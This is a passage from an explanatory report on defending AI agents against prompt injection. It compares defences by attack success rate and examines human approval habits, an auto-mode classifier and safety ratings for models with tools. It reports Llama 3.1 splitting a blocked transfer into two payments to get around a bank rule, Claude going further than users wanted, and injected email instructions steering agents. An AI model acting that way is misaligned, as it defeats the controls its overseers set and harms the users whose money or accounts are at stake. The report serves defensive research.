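different courses of action, if everything else stays the same. Every action must also pass an administrator's permanent rules. In tests, a typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals. Even the lowest of these figures add up to 24 bits, which allow almost 17 million courses of action, so the formula alone gives little protection. The researchers set the limits too high to matter in their main tests, and credit the results to the hidden text, the rules and the user's approval.

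The table compares Trident with other defences on 45 tasks, using GPT-4.1. In 43 of the tasks, part of the plan came from the text that contained the attack. Progent has a language model write rules about which calls are permitted and revise them as results arrive. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy it is and hides untrusted data from the planning model. In the table, a careful user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action.

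| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks if the user approves everything | Successful attacks with a careful user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% (no requests) | 68.1% (no requests) |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% (no requests) | 0% (no requests) |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% (no requests) | 0.1% (no requests) |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 7.0 to 41.8% across four models | 11.9% |
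| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0% |

Progent does worst with a careful user because planted text can influence how it revises its list of permitted actions. The attacker's action may be added to the list before the user sees any request that shows it. CaMeL and the plain version of FIDES block nearly every attack, but they also keep the agent from doing most of its work. Trident, the most elaborate design, isn't always the most useful. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 64.4 per cent of tasks, while FIDES with approvals completed 75.2 per cent. Trident with GPT-4.1 also cost about 10 cents a run, compared with just over one cent for an undefended agent.

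Trident was most vulnerable when the user asked the agent to do what an email said, because the attacker's instruction then looked just like the ones the user wanted the agent to follow. In these cases, 13.9 to 27.8 per cent of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything, depending on the model.

### What people do with approval requests

The defences that let the most work get done in these tests rely on a person to read each request. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and that many stop paying close attention. The percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also accept most requests if most were harmless.

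Many users switch off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among those who have reached 750 sessions. Some of the increase may come from people changing a default they never liked.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions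 happened because users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Interrupting the agent also cannot recall an email it has already sent.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A Claude model classified 73 per cent of them as having some human involvement. This is an upper bound, because the model sometimes marked calls as involving a person when none was involved. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, where people have more steps to check and mistakes are harder to spot.

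Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible calls would interrupt its user once or twice in a task with 200 calls, instead of 200 times. With so few requests, people might read each one properly. But the scaffold would have to recognise the irreversible calls in advance. Nearly half of the calls in the sample also came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo, so the share may be much higher for an agent that handles a company's letters and payments.

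Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly recommend matching checks to risk. Low-risk actions would go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. They also warn that human review isn't a real check if reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to refuse.

Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every one of an agent's actions, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its evidence about how people use approvals supports the conclusion. That evidence doesn't count against a law requiring confirmation only for actions that can't be undone.

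In the Trident tests, at most 0.6 per cent of attacks would have succeeded if users had wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that showed the attacker's action. However, fewer than one request in eleven showed such an action, even though every run contained an attack. In ordinary use, a person might approve thousands of harmless requests before a dangerous one appears.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most user approvals with a classifier. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve actions it should block. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would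 otherwise switch off approvals altogether, but not as a substitute for careful review of important systems.

### Rating a model whose tools can change

Even if a developer tests a model thoroughly before release, a customer can connect it to a new tool the next day. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report a growing recognition that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model. A safety rating is therefore valid only for the combination of model, tools and permissions it was given to.

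Developers can't account for tools by adding a fixed allowance, because the effect of tools varies too much between tests. Tools raised recent models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam only modestly, but at the simulated bank, a transfer tool led Llama 3.1 to break rules it had always followed in text. The exam scores alone gave no reason to expect the result at the bank.

The EU's AI Act takes some account of this. Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The list includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. But the Act also presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and adding tools later doesn't change that number.

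The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes further and counts access to tools as a possible source of risk. Developers who follow it should test models with tools like those they expect people to use, and update their risk report if additional tools materially change what a model can do.

Company frameworks from 2025 contain similar provisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new agents that substantially extend what OpenAI's systems can do, and major changes in how the company deploys an existing model. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to test models with suitable scaffolds, so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build.

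All these rules work best for tools that the developer supplies. Anthropic says it has limited visibility into the agents its customers build, and can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same agent's session. If a customer gives a model a payment function, Anthropic may see the individual calls without knowing whether a person approves them. The customer is better placed to test the model with the function, but may lack the staff and expertise.

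A developer can also try to train a model to respect limits whatever tools it gets. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to fail a task rather than work around a rule. At the simulated bank, a model that followed this code would report that it couldn't transfer $2,000, instead of sending two payments of $1,000. The drawback is that some tasks will fail because a rule is badly written, even though nobody would have minded the model working around it.

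According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is unknown how well a model would follow it. Llama's instructions at the bank already prohibited split payments, but it made them anyway. A company that must enforce the limit would still have to make the bank's software block the second payment.
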